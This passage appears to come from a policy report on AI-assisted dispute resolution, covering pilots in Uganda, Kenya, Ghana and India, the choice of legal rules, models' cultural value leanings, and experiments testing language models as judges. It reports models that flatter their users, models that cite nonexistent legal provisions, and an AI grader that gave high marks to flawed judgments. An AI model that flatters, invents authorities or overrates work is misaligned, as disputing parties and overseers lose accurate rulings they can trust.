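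Uganda's WakiliBot serves the complainant instead. *Testing an AI-Powered Consumer Protection Tool to Improve Redress*, from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), reports that more than 75% of users of digital financial services in Uganda reported a problem in the previous year, and that most never took action or got it resolved. In an earlier programme, human case workers raised the rate of resolved complaints but cost too much to expand. WakiliBot explains people's rights, helps them submit a complaint and tells them how to escalate it. It combines fixed rules with a language model, and is meant to work by text message and voice as well as online, so a basic phone is enough.

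The Ugandan pilot starts with 100 to 150 users and could grow to 10,000 if the chatbot performs well enough. The researchers will compare the chatbot's answers with standards written by lawyers and record its cost. Results are due in 2027. Even a very accurate chatbot might not get anyone's money back, because the payment company still decides the complaint. IPA plans a separate evaluation of the chatbot's impact after the pilot.

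Other African projects are further from deciding disputes. In Ghana, the company Kwame AI is giving its legal platform free to the state Legal Aid Commission, according to Tech Labari's *Kwame AI Launches Pro Bono Version of Its Legal Platform*. In Malawi, the Frontier Technologies Hub ran six focus groups with more than 50 lawyers, judicial officers, students and academics on using AI to reduce legal-aid backlogs, and recommended a small pilot. Thomson Reuters describes Barefoot Law in Uganda and Empowerline in Malawi as working to help people understand and use the law.

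| Project | Who uses the AI | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Legora tool, Kenya | Paralegals and chiefs | Pilot, no results yet |
| WakiliBot, Uganda | People with a complaint | Pilot, results due in 2027 |
| Kwame AI, Ghana | Legal Aid Commission | Announced, no outcomes reported |
| Legal-aid study, Malawi | None yet | Focus groups |

Measured results from South Asian villages are even harder to find. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Panchayati Raj, which oversees village councils, launched SabhaSaar, a tool that turns recordings of village assemblies into minutes. The tool doesn't rule on disputes, but good minutes could help if neighbours later disagree about what the assembly decided.

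### Carrying out advice without a sanction

A chatbot cannot move money or expel anyone, so the only person certain to act on its answer is the one who asked. The first trader can apologise the next morning if the chatbot says to, but the partner can ignore an answer that says the partner owes 60 dollars. The easiest answers to carry out are therefore those that go against the person asking, which models that flatter their users give least often.

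Any pressure on the partner comes from the value of the partnership. Suppose sharing the stall is worth 10 dollars a month more to each trader than working alone, and the discount factor is 0.9. By the compliance condition in the first section, the partner would pay up to 90 dollars to keep the arrangement, so a threat to leave would get the first trader the 60 dollars. At a discount factor of 0.8, the partner would pay at most 40 dollars, and the threat would fail. The chatbot doesn't change these limits, but it may make the first trader more confident of being right and quicker to threaten. If the partner did pay the supplier and stole nothing, but refuses the demand out of pride, each trader loses a partnership worth 90 dollars at the higher discount factor.

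Some settlements need no pressure because both sides do their part at the same time. In the jersey dispute, the buyer can hand back the jersey and delete the review as the seller pays the refund. A mediator, human or AI, can look for exchanges like this and break larger ones into small steps, so that neither side has ever done much more than the other. A promise to repay 60 dollars over six months is weaker, since the partner can stop after the second payment.

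A chief's ruling is easier to enforce than a chatbot's answer. The village hears both neighbours and then the decision, and people can refuse to lend tools or help with the harvest if the loser ignores it. They have little reason to do that for an answer on one person's phone, particularly if they know that only one side described the dispute. If both neighbours had agreed to ask the chatbot and read the answer out together, the village might treat it more like a ruling.

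Social pressure also has limits. Rising land values in Kenya have raised the stakes of unclear property rights, and a neighbour who gains a plot worth 5,000 dollars may value it more than the village's goodwill. The winner then needs a court or a land office, where a settlement with proper documents stands a better chance. In land disputes, the Kenyan tool may be most useful for getting the paperwork right.

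## Whose rules the system applies

When a Kenyan chief settles a boundary dispute, the chief and the neighbours usually know whether the ruling rests on statute or local custom. When an AI system drafts the ruling, the neighbours may get a clear, well-argued answer without ever learning where its rules came from.

### Where a rule can come from

Two traders in one town may live under several sets of rules at once, which scholars call legal pluralism. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025) describes how Bangladesh combines colonial-era common law, acts of parliament, Islamic law on family matters and the customary law of indigenous communities. The state there recognises the Islamic and customary rules. The legal scholar John Griffiths argued in 1986 that pluralism also exists without state recognition, because people live by rules that no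 state made. The customs of New York's diamond dealers are an example.

An AI system adds two more sources, the operator's instructions and the values that the model picked up in training.

| Source of the rule | Who chose it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The parties, though one side often drafted it | Unless it breaks a law that parties cannot opt out of |
| National law | Legislature and courts | Some rules override the contract, others only fill its gaps |
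| Trade or local custom | Traders or neighbours, over many years | Where the contract is silent or the parties adopt it |
| Religious law | Religious scholars and authorities | Where the state gives it force or the parties adopt it |
| Platform policy | The platform | As part of the terms that users accept |
| Operator's instructions | The operator | No legal force of their own, but they steer the model |
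| Values from training | The developer, often without intending it | No legal force, but they fill whatever gaps remain |

Arbitration statutes mostly settle conflicts between these sources in a similar way. Under the UNCITRAL Model Law, a United Nations template from 1985 that many countries have adopted, the arbitrator applies the law that the parties chose. If they chose none, the arbitrator decides which law applies. The arbitrator must always follow the contract and take trade custom into account, and can rule by general fairness only if both sides have expressly allowed it. Indian law is stricter about purely domestic disputes, in which arbitrators must apply Indian law unless the parties have authorised a ruling by fairness. A court can refuse to enforce a foreign award that conflicts with its own country's public policy.

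Developers train models to give an operator's instructions priority over what users submit, so a contract clause that chooses Kenyan law may have no effect unless the operator tells the model to respect it. Models can follow such an instruction very well. In a test in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran 2026), GPT-5 had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed a car accident, and it chose the right state every time. Problems arise when nobody has told the model which rules to use.

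### A loan and a flood

A wholesaler lends a shopkeeper goods worth 1,000 dollars, and the shopkeeper agrees to pay 1,300 in six months. Two months later a flood destroys the stock.

Under the contract, the shopkeeper owes 1,300 dollars. If national law caps interest at 12% a year, six months' interest is at most 60 dollars, so the shopkeeper owes 1,060. Under a religious ban on interest, the shopkeeper owes only the original 1,000. If local custom splits such losses equally, the shopkeeper pays 500 and the wholesaler bears the other 500.

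The cap stops the wholesaler from collecting 1,300 but doesn't stop anyone from agreeing to less, so the two lower sums are also lawful if the wholesaler accepted the rule behind them. If both sides had agreed to put the loan under religious law, 1,000 would be a proper ruling, and if they had authorised a ruling based on fairness, 500 could be. If they had done neither, a ruling of 500 would take 560 dollars from the wholesaler with no legal basis.

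How much the shopkeeper owes also depends on how the deal is described. Many Muslim jurists allow a seller to charge more for later payment, so if this was a sale on credit and not a loan, the full 1,300 may be due. If the wholesaler invested in the shop under a profit-sharing partnership, the wholesaler would usually bear the loss of the capital unless the shopkeeper was at fault, and the shopkeeper might owe nothing. Software that summarises the file before ruling could therefore decide the case by calling the deal a "loan" in its summary.

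The operator's wording can have the same effect without mentioning any source of law:

| Instruction to the model | Rule it favours | Shopkeeper pays |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the balance outstanding. | Contract | 1,300 |
| Work out what the lender can lawfully collect. | Statute | 1,060 |
| Return to the lender what the lender handed over. | Ban on interest | 1,000 |
| Propose how the two sides should bear the flood damage. | Shared losses | 500 |

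These prompts are illustrations, and a particular model might interpret one differently, but each looks like a neutral description of the task. An operator paid by wholesalers could favour the lender by asking for the outstanding balance, without writing "favour the lender" in the prompt.

An operator could easily make the choice of rule visible by having the model calculate the sum under every rule that either side relies on, then report which rule it applied and who chose it. The shopkeeper would then see that 1,300 was one of four possible answers and could object to the choice of rule.

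### Values from training

If a system is told only to decide fairly, it relies on the values it absorbed in training. Most of the evidence on those values comes from opinion surveys. In 2024, Tao and colleagues asked five of OpenAI's GPT models ten standard survey questions on matters such as religion, abortion and trust in other people, and compared the answers with national surveys from 107 countries. The models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt brought the later models closer to local opinion for 71–81% of countries, as *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts.

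Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with 12 models, including Chinese ones and one built for Arabic. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the researchers' map of national values. The other ten all fell in the half where people put more weight on tolerance and self-expression than on economic and physical security. But changing the prompt's tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries. In 42% of model-question combinations, this kind of noise was larger than the differences between models. The general Western lean is therefore much better established than the position of any one model.

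Current models know more about other countries. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, how people in 40 countries would answer survey questions about their values. The models' answers were generally close to each country's latest survey result but several years out of date, and they rarely reflected a change in the direction a country's values were moving.

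A model may know local values without applying them in its advice. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave three models ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, and varied the user's country and language. On a scale from 1 (put the group first) to 5 (put the individual first), the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the same country. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points more group-minded than the survey answers, which suggests that the models had learned an old stereotype. The scores are rough, because other language models graded the advice and each dilemma was matched to a single survey question.

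Part of the gap depends on how the operator prompts the model. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, found that telling GPT-5.4 the user's country closed only about 2% of the distance between its answers and that country's survey results. Asking it to predict how a person from there would answer closed 21%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the figure was about 6% either way. An operator who wants local norms should therefore ask the model to state them before it rules, rather than only naming the country. But even a perfect forecast gives only the country's average opinion, and the wholesaler never agreed to be bound by that.

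The language of the prompt is another hidden choice. According to *Clash of Languages* (2026), the position that a model treats as politically neutral shifts with the prompting language, but no language leans the same way on every topic. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) tested twenty models and found that changes such as the topic or the role assigned to the model could move its score by more than 20% of the scale, although the ranking of the models held. If the wholesaler writes in English and the shopkeeper in Swahili, the operator has to pick a language for the model's instructions. It can't predict from a general rule which side that will help, so it would have to run the same disputes in both languages to find out.

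None of these studies asked a model to rule on a debt. An individualist lean might make a model more likely to hold the shopkeeper to the signed 1,300 and less likely to divide the loss between the parties, but this is a guess that hasn't been tested on loan disputes.

### Laws that models know badly

A model may also have the right instructions but not know the law. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) asked three free models which article of a data-protection law covered a given subject. They named the right article 94–100% of the time for the European Union's law, but only 7–40% of the time for Saudi Arabia's. Most of their answers about the Saudi law named the wrong article, usually with high confidence. One model answered only a small part of the question set, but the gap was large for all three.

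Asking in Arabic instead of English made no consistent difference. The models had learned less about the Saudi law, and they did worst on deadlines that appear only in its regulations. Interest caps are often set in regulations too, and governments change them. A model that used an old cap of 18% would order the shopkeeper to pay 1,090 instead of 1,060, and both traders might miss the error.

The difference also appears between rich cities. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) gave the models behind three chatbots the same 100 everyday legal problems, set in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The models misdescribed the law in 45% of answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Errors appeared in 39% of the answers that cited Australia's federal employment act, but in every answer that cited the tenancy act of New South Wales, a single state. These models date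 from late 2024 and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but the pattern of better answers for bigger jurisdictions will probably outlast the exact rates.

Models do worse in languages that few people write online. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tests models on official statistics about Nigeria, and leading models became less accurate as the language of the question became rarer on the web. *Cross Lingual Transfer in Tulu Legal Comprehension* (Shetty, Setty and Vidra, 2026) tested whether three small models could sort 60 short legal complaints by type. The complaints were written for the study in Tulu, a language of a few million speakers in southern India. Without help, the models got 42–48% right, compared with 25% for always choosing the most common type. One model classified a complaint about a stranger living on the speaker's land as a housing dispute instead of a land dispute. In a real forum, that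 mistake could lead the system to apply the wrong body of law before anyone had looked at the facts.

In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026), giving six small models the relevant section of Bangladeshi law raised the accuracy of five of them by 12–21%, in both Bangla and English. An operator who knows which statute applies can therefore close much of the gap by giving the model the current version.

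Religious law is harder because there may be no single current version. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 718 questions drawn from 38 classical texts and seven schools of Islamic law. The best model was right 68% of the time and invented material in 21% of its answers. Six of the nine accepted a false premise in the question more than 40% of the time, so a system may well accept a religious rule that a lender confidently misstates. The schools can also reach different answers that are each correct by their own methods. In an earlier test that Elmahjub and colleagues describe, GPT-4o scored 56% on questions from the Hanafi school, which is widespread in South Asia, and 37% on questions from the Maliki school of North and West Africa. If a contract only mentions "Islamic law", the system could therefore apply the wrong school's rules to a dispute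 in Senegal.

Unwritten custom is the least tested of all. A Moroccan set of about 1,700 exam questions includes some customary rules, but these cover only custom that somebody has already written down. Models can't look up a village's unwritten rule on flood losses, so whoever describes it to the operator has a lot of power over the answer.

### Who should choose the rules

If the system applies state law, anyone can check a ruling against a published text. A legislature can debate the interest cap and change it, the cap protects a shopkeeper who had no power to negotiate, and a court is likely to enforce an award that respects it. But where courts are weak, traders may never have followed the cap. If shopkeepers repay 1,060 dollars a loan, the wholesaler loses money when more than 5.7% of them never pay, whereas at 1,300 dollars the limit is 23%. If defaults run at 10% and a forum strictly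 applies the cap, wholesalers may stop lending or lend where no forum can monitor them. That is a reason to change the cap, but a private operator has no mandate to do so by ignoring it.

Letting the parties choose respects people who share a faith or a trade and want its rules. But the lender usually writes the clause, as with the Indian loan platforms. Two merchants who let a respected elder decide by general fairness also know something of the elder's character, whereas if they give an AI arbitrator the same power, they accept values that come partly from its training and partly from a prompt they have not read. The operator could reduce this problem by publishing sample rulings on cases like the flood loan, so both sides could see roughly what "fair" would mean before agreeing.

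A community's traditional rules can also make economic sense. Suppose the wholesaler makes 100 of these loans and five shops lose their stock in unrelated accidents. If everyone paid 1,300, the wholesaler would collect 130,000 dollars. If the five paid only 500 each, the others would have to pay 1,342 to bring in the same total. Each shopkeeper would in effect pay 42 dollars for insurance against owing 1,300 with an empty shop. The arrangement fails if a single flood ruins the whole market, and it depends on everyone knowing the custom when they set the price. If a forum applied both the custom and the cap, the wholesaler would collect only 103,200 dollars on 100,000 lent, a return of 3.2% before any ordinary defaults. Rules that work separately can therefore make lending unattractive when a model combines them.

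One rule for a whole platform suits trade between strangers in different countries, because a seller who ships to thirty countries can learn one refund rule but not thirty. Cupido notes that linguistic and cultural distance makes cross-border disputes harder to settle, in addition to the doubt over which law applies. Crypto-assets are an extreme case because the people, platform and equipment behind a single transaction may be in several countries, with no obvious intermediary. Arnone and Giacalone explain in *Designing Inclusive Crypto-Asset Dispute Resolution* (2026) that even identifying the competent authority is then difficult. However, the platform writes its refund rule in its own interest, as it does the rules it enforces against its users, and a national consumer law may still override the refund rule.

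These positions can be combined by ranking the rules. State protections that nobody can waive would come first, then any rules that both sides knowingly chose, then the custom of a community to which both belong. A platform's standard rule would cover the remaining cases, especially small sales across borders. Under this order the shopkeeper would never owe more than 1,060, and would owe 500 only if the wholesaler belonged to the community or had agreed to its custom.

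### Women and minorities under community rules

Customary rules often favour the people who have the most say in stating them. Many give land to sons and nothing to daughters. South Africa's Constitutional Court struck down a rule of this kind in 2004, and Nigeria's Supreme Court did so in 2014 for an Igbo custom that barred daughters from inheriting from their fathers. An AI forum that applied such a custom in thousands of small cases could undo those rulings in practice, since few of the daughters would reach a higher court. Ontario took a stricter approach in 2006, after a public dispute over plans for Islamic tribunals, and ended binding family arbitration under any law other than that of Ontario or another part of Canada.

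Defenders of community forums reply that a ban helps a woman only if she can get to a court. If she can't, her only alternative to a customary ruling may be no ruling at all. Custom also changes. In 2008 South Africa's Constitutional Court upheld a community's decision to let a woman become its chief, although past practice had reserved the position for men. Statutes have also discriminated against women in many countries, so moving to state law does not guarantee equal treatment.

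Both arguments have force, and a minimum standard addresses much of each. Kenya's 2010 constitution encourages traditional dispute resolution but does not allow it to violate the bill of rights. An operator could put the same limit in its system's instructions, such as a rule that sex may not affect a share of land, and test whether the system follows it by running an inheritance case twice, with the son and daughter swapped the second time. The operator could also ask women as well as elders to describe the custom before loading the description into the system.

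Minorities need a different safeguard, because a migrant trader may never have heard of loss-sharing and a Christian borrower has no reason to accept an Islamic rule. The forum should apply community rules only when both sides belong to the community and confirm that they want those rules. Someone may agree only because their family would punish a refusal, so the system should ask each side privately and not tell the other side the answer.

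The model's own values would be a poor substitute for a written rule. In Jeripity Venkata's test, the models' advice was about 1.8 points more individualist than surveyed local opinion on women's careers after marriage and on arranged marriage, the largest gaps in that direction. Some women would welcome that. But the same models were slightly more deferential than local opinion about challenging a manager, which might hurt a woman in a dispute with her employer. A written rule gives her the same protection in both cases, and she can point to it if the system breaks it.

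### One model's norms everywhere

Chiefs in a hundred villages might settle flood loans in a dozen ways, but if they all used the same model with the same prompt, most would probably settle them the same way. Elmahjub and colleagues warn of a "legal monoculture" in Islamic law, where a chatbot trained on a single source of religious rulings could hide the differences between legal schools. Jeripity Venkata raises the broader concern that leading models push users everywhere towards similar values. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had almost exactly the same individualist lean, although rival companies built them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned about half as far.

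Training data is one likely cause. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* describes a study of more than 1,800 datasets, the vast majority of which came from Europe and North America, followed by East Asia. Creators in Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2%.

Uniform rules predate AI and have benefits. European empires imposed their legal codes on much of the world, and countries today voluntarily adopt common sales and arbitration rules because these make trade easier. AI can also be more flexible than a judge trained in one system, which partly answers the monoculture worry. The same model can apply the 1,060 rule in one town and the 500 rule in the next if the operator supplies both. Users can also switch models. *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (Fenech-Borg, 2025) compared GPT-4 with the Chinese model ERNIE Bot and found that each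 leaned towards the dominant norms of the place its training data came from. Both models are now old, and a choice between American and Chinese norms still doesn't give a village its own.

The flexibility reply is the stronger one, but it works only for rules that someone has written into the instructions. For anything the instructions don't cover, the system relies on its training, which is the same in every village. Written rules can also become outdated. A chief can soften a custom when circumstances change, and neighbours may copy the new ruling in the next dispute. A model that gets the same description of the custom for ten years will keep applying it even after the village has changed its practice. To prevent this, the operator could return every year or two, read out how the system would settle a few sample cases, including the flood loan, and change the instructions if people no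 longer agree with the answers.

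## How well language models judge

Once an operator has settled which rules apply, its system still has to apply them correctly to the facts. Researchers have tested language models on a war-crimes appeal, a car accident, public contracts and stolen vehicles. Several of these experiments used models that are now old. The experiments also measured success in different ways, so their scores mean little unless the reader knows what each one counted as a right answer.

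### What counts as correct

Suppose a contract lets a contractor withhold a roofer's payment for "defective work", and the roof leaks only in severe storms. Researchers could compare a model's ruling with the words of the contract, a court's decision on a similar roof, or the majority view of five arbitrators. If the roof had no tiles, all three would support the same ruling. With the storm leak, the contract's words don't settle the matter, the court may have been wrong, and a three-to-two majority would leave out the views of two experienced arbitrators.

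*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how three examiners trained by Thailand's bar council and 26 language models marked the same 15 exam answers. Where the marking rules covered a point, all 29 markers agreed closely. Where the rules were silent, two examiners read the question one way and the third read it another, equally reasonable way. Of the 26 models, 22 followed the majority's reading or came close to it. An operator who picks the model that agrees most with human experts will therefore get the majority view, and the parties may never learn that there was another.

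Models can also disagree on questions that have no agreed answer. Suppose a roofer has promised a job for 18,000 dollars and then gets an offer of 25,000 for the same week. The roofer could pay the first customer the extra 3,000 dollars a replacement would cost and still be 4,000 ahead. Some legal economists think the roofer should break the contract, while others think a promise should bind even when breaking it is profitable. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment in which five models made 158,388 decisions on this kind of question. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The models were giving advice, not ruling on a claim, but an operator's choice of model as arbitrator might also determine which theory of contract is applied.

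### The war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, the best-known experiment on AI judging, Posner and Saran (2026) gave a language model an appeal that real judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal comes from the case of Momčilo Perišić, who headed the Yugoslav army's general staff and sent support to Bosnian Serb forces that attacked civilians. The legal question was whether someone who helps an army is guilty of its crimes only if the help was "specifically directed" at them.

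Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had used the case in an experiment with 31 US federal judges in 2016, and later repeated it with 91 law students. They varied the precedent and the defendant. Half the participants read an earlier ruling that specific direction was unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction, and the other half read one that favoured overturning it. The defendant was either a remorseful Croat who had gone on to work for reconciliation or a Serb who mocked the tribunal. Remorse after the war should not affect whether someone is guilty of a crime committed during it, although Posner and Saran concede that a judge might treat it as evidence of the defendant's intent.

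Posner and Saran gave the same materials to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The trial judgment was about 164,000 words, too long for the model, so it worked from summaries of that judgment and of the earlier ruling. They ran each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. The figures for judges and students are calculated from the published differences between groups, so they may be off by a point.

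| Earlier ruling pointed to | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Remorseful | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Upholding | Mocking | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Overturning | Remorseful | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Overturning | Mocking | 72% | 88% | 61% |

When the earlier ruling supported conviction, the judges upheld the conviction of the mocking defendant every time, but that of the remorseful one only 40% of the time. GPT-4o and the students treated the two men almost alike. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons.

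The table supports a weaker claim than Posner and Saran's conclusion that GPT-4o applied precedent correctly. When the earlier ruling pointed towards overturning the conviction, the model still upheld it 76% of the time. Precedent changed its rate of upholding by 22 percentage points, compared with about 32 for the students. Posner and Saran suspect that the model leans towards upholding because appeal courts uphold most real convictions. The judges upheld more convictions when precedent favoured overturning them, but this may be chance, because the 31 judges were spread over four versions, an average of fewer than eight each.

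Telling GPT-4o to consider sympathy did not make it behave more like the judges, and it often dismissed the defendant's remorse as irrelevant. When asked to decide as a legal realist, meaning someone who thinks judges should look beyond the rules to consequences, it still upheld the conviction and explained why the rule was good policy. Sympathy affected its decisions only when it played a legal scholar reviewing the trial court, and then it was more likely to endorse the conviction of the remorseful man.

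Of fourteen further runs, most on newer models, twelve also came out closer to the students than to the judges, including both runs of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which read the full documents. The two exceptions were both runs of GPT-4.1, which ruled against the precedent more often than with it at one randomness setting and followed the precedent at another.

### Is following the rule better judging?

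Posner and Saran doubt that the model was the better judge, because the students ruled much as it did and few people would prefer to have students as judges. They also point out that law is always incomplete, and that human judges avoid absurd results by bending a rule when it fits badly. They suggest letting AI decide low-stakes disputes that depend on mechanical rules, with human judges reviewing the results.

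The comparison with students proves less than it seems to. Experience may make judges better at reading facts and choosing remedies, but also more willing to put their own sense of fairness above the rule. Students could then be worse judges overall and still be better at ignoring a defendant's charm. Bending rules also helps some people more than others. A sympathetic judge might grant relief to the shopkeeper who lost stock in the flood, but also to a well-spoken wholesaler whose story about unpaid suppliers is less true. A judge who can't be charmed would clearly appeal to people who distrust courts because of favouritism.

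*Silicon Formalism* provides stronger evidence for recent models. In its car-accident test, GPT-5 always chose the right state's law. Posner and Saran took the test from an experiment with 61 US federal judges. Kansas capped the victim's compensation for pain and Nebraska did not. The versions varied where the crash happened, whether the forum used a firm rule or a flexible standard for choosing between the two states' laws, and which party the file made more likeable. The judges' answers had no measurable connection to the law or to sympathy for either party. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones* reports that some judges made mistakes of fact or law. But a flexible standard allows more than one reasonable answer, so a few of these errors may have been defensible.

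### Better advocates win more often

Both of those tests held the arguments fixed, but in a real dispute one side often argues better. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much this sways language models. They wanted questions on which good lawyers disagree, so they chose 15 appeals in which the judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Large and small models, in 20 set-ups with different amounts of reasoning, then decided the cases in about 24,000 trials.

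The advocates argued randomly assigned sides, so each would win half the time before a judge that ignored advocacy. On average, the stronger advocate won 58–71% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairings, it won between 63% and more than 90% of the time, or 66–79% when the judges were the largest models tested from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

Some persuadability is desirable, because a judge should be able to change course in response to arguments. Part of the effect came from the substance of the arguments. When an advocate model received the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case, it beat a copy of itself without them in all eight match-ups, though mostly by small margins. But people did not notice some of what swayed the models. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on the better one in only 100, barely more than the 90 expected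 from guessing. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the models did. The models also consistently ranked GPT-4o's last, but neither graduate did.

If a lender's submissions won it 70% of evenly balanced cases instead of 50%, it would win 200 more cases in every 1,000. A borrower can narrow that gap far more cheaply than in court, because a chatbot on a phone may write nearly as well as the lender's. Parties can also tailor submissions to sway a model, so skill at handling models is itself an advantage.

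Making more arguments didn't reliably help a side win. The side with more arguments won 55–59% of the time under all four set-ups of Alibaba's Qwen models, but only 43–45% of the time under Gemini 3 Pro.

Suttle and Lillis also found that a model can be more easily persuaded to change a decision when it is shown that it made the decision itself. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to decide a case without arguments, then showed it its decision followed by an argument for the other side. It switched in 55–66% of trials, compared with 11–18% when it saw the same argument without its earlier decision. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro switched in only 6–11% of trials when shown their earlier decisions. A forum that let the loser reply to the ruling in the same conversation could therefore reverse it just because the loser objected. Starting a fresh session with both sides' arguments should reduce the risk.

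### The order of the arguments

Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties in the opposite order. The winner changed in 11–58% of trials, depending on the judge. Mistral Small 3.2 ruled for the second party 65% of the time. The smallest OpenAI model, with reasoning turned down, changed its answer more than half the time.

Some of the changes after swapping the order are ordinary randomness. When given no arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time. Two runs of such a model would differ in 8–15% of cases, so its 11% change rate after the swap is no evidence that order mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two runs should differ in 3–6% of cases. Swapping the order changed its answer in 18% of cases, which is probably a real order effect.

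An operator can deal with this cheaply by running each case in both orders and sending any with differing results to a person. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a person would review about one hard case in six. Ordinary debt disputes should need less review, because Suttle and Lillis deliberately chose questions on which experts split.

### The same case twice

A language model may also decide the same case differently if asked to decide it again. Posner and Saran repeated their 100 GPT-4o runs with the same settings and the same seeds, numbers meant to make a model's random choices repeatable. The outcome changed in 24 of them. Given the rates in the table, unrelated runs would have produced about 20 changes, so the seeds had no visible effect. A mocking defendant with the law on his side had roughly a 40% chance of getting a different result on a second run.

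As with the AI juries, taking the majority of several runs helps only if the model is usually right. GPT-4o upheld that defendant's conviction 72% of the time. With a majority vote over five runs, it would have upheld the conviction 86% of the time, so if overturning was correct, voting would have made the system wrong more often.

*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports two comparisons, each covering 30 questions about contracts. In the first, 24 answers stayed the same, but three of those repeated a mistake. In the second, 25 stayed the same, and four of those repeated a mistake. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) finds that a judge can become more consistent across repeated runs while becoming more sensitive to how the operator words the prompt. An operator who tests only repeated runs could therefore miss the larger problem of sensitivity to wording.

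Models can also be inconsistent before the ruling, when they identify the issues in a case. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model listed the legal issues in 50 court judgments twice under identical settings. The two lists overlapped by 78%, where 100% means identical, which was about as much as the model's lists overlapped with a human expert's (73–84%). If a system's summary leaves out the question of whether the borrower received the goods, the ruling probably won't address it. The American Arbitration Association protects against this by letting the parties correct the summaries.

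The model can also change between cases. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges* warns that the same commercial model may answer the same question differently a few months later. It also describes a test in which adding the irrelevant remark that red is the best colour in the world changed a model's answer to a legal question about tomatoes.

### Fluent judgments with invented law

Choosing a winner is easier than writing a judgment that would survive review. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) tested three models on the exam that qualifies lawyers to sit on Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The models had the same time limits as the human candidates, and software that searched statutes and past rulings for them. The official examiners marked the written judgments, with a pass mark of 50 out of 100. GPT-4o then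 marked the same judgments, given the official criteria and a correct analysis.

| Model | Knowledge test | Judgment, marked by examiners | Judgment, marked by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik (a small Polish model) | 70% | 8 | 85 |

Claude's 40% partly reflects a technical limit, since it answered only 30 of the 50 questions in time and got 20 right. On the written judgment, all three models scored zero out of 30 for their use of legal provisions. They cited articles that don't exist or were irrelevant to the point, and GPT-4.1 invented a legal problem, though the examiners said its judgment at first looked professionally drafted. When GPT-4o graded the same judgments, it gave each one 28 out of 30 for legal provisions, so a forum that used it to check another model's drafts would have passed all three.

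The scores need some caution. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do much better. The published feedback is also inconsistent. Claude was criticized for naming one adjudicator because the case needed three, while GPT-4.1 was criticized for naming several because the case needed one. The exam gave little weight to who won, and Claude's outcome was largely correct. A correct outcome might satisfy the winner, but a loser who wants to challenge the ruling needs it to give sound reasons.

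The models did far better on formal checks. On 101 past cases, GPT-4.1 was right 98.6% of the time on yes-or-no questions such as whether a representative had filed the appeal. These tasks suit a forum with few staff, although on some questions most cases had the same answer. For example, only 4% of the appeals were late, so a program that marked every appeal as on time would be right 96% of the time.

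Software can partly solve the problem of invented authorities by checking whether every cited article exists in an official database. Arbitrus's makers reported no invented authorities in their own test. It is harder to check whether a real article supports the sentence that cites it. An earlier study described by Karp and colleagues found hallucinations in 17–33% of answers from commercial legal research tools, although those tools searched real databases.

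### Insurance claims and conflicting stories

The experiment closest to everyday disputes in a country with crowded courts is *DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025), from India. It used 104 motor-insurance disputes decided by India's national consumer commission and 351 internet domain-name disputes from the World Intellectual Property Organization. The system, meant to help a human decision-maker, took a majority vote of three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

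Vehicle owners won 66% of the insurance cases, so a rule that always backed the owner would be right that often. The three models together were right 67% of the time when asked only to name the stronger party, and 80% when they first had to grade each argument as strong or weak. With 104 cases the margin of error is about eight points, so the 80% result is probably a real improvement over the simple rule. The models did worse at deciding what each side should get. On individual demands, such as interest at 10%, the best result was 63%, compared with 60% for always giving the more common answer.

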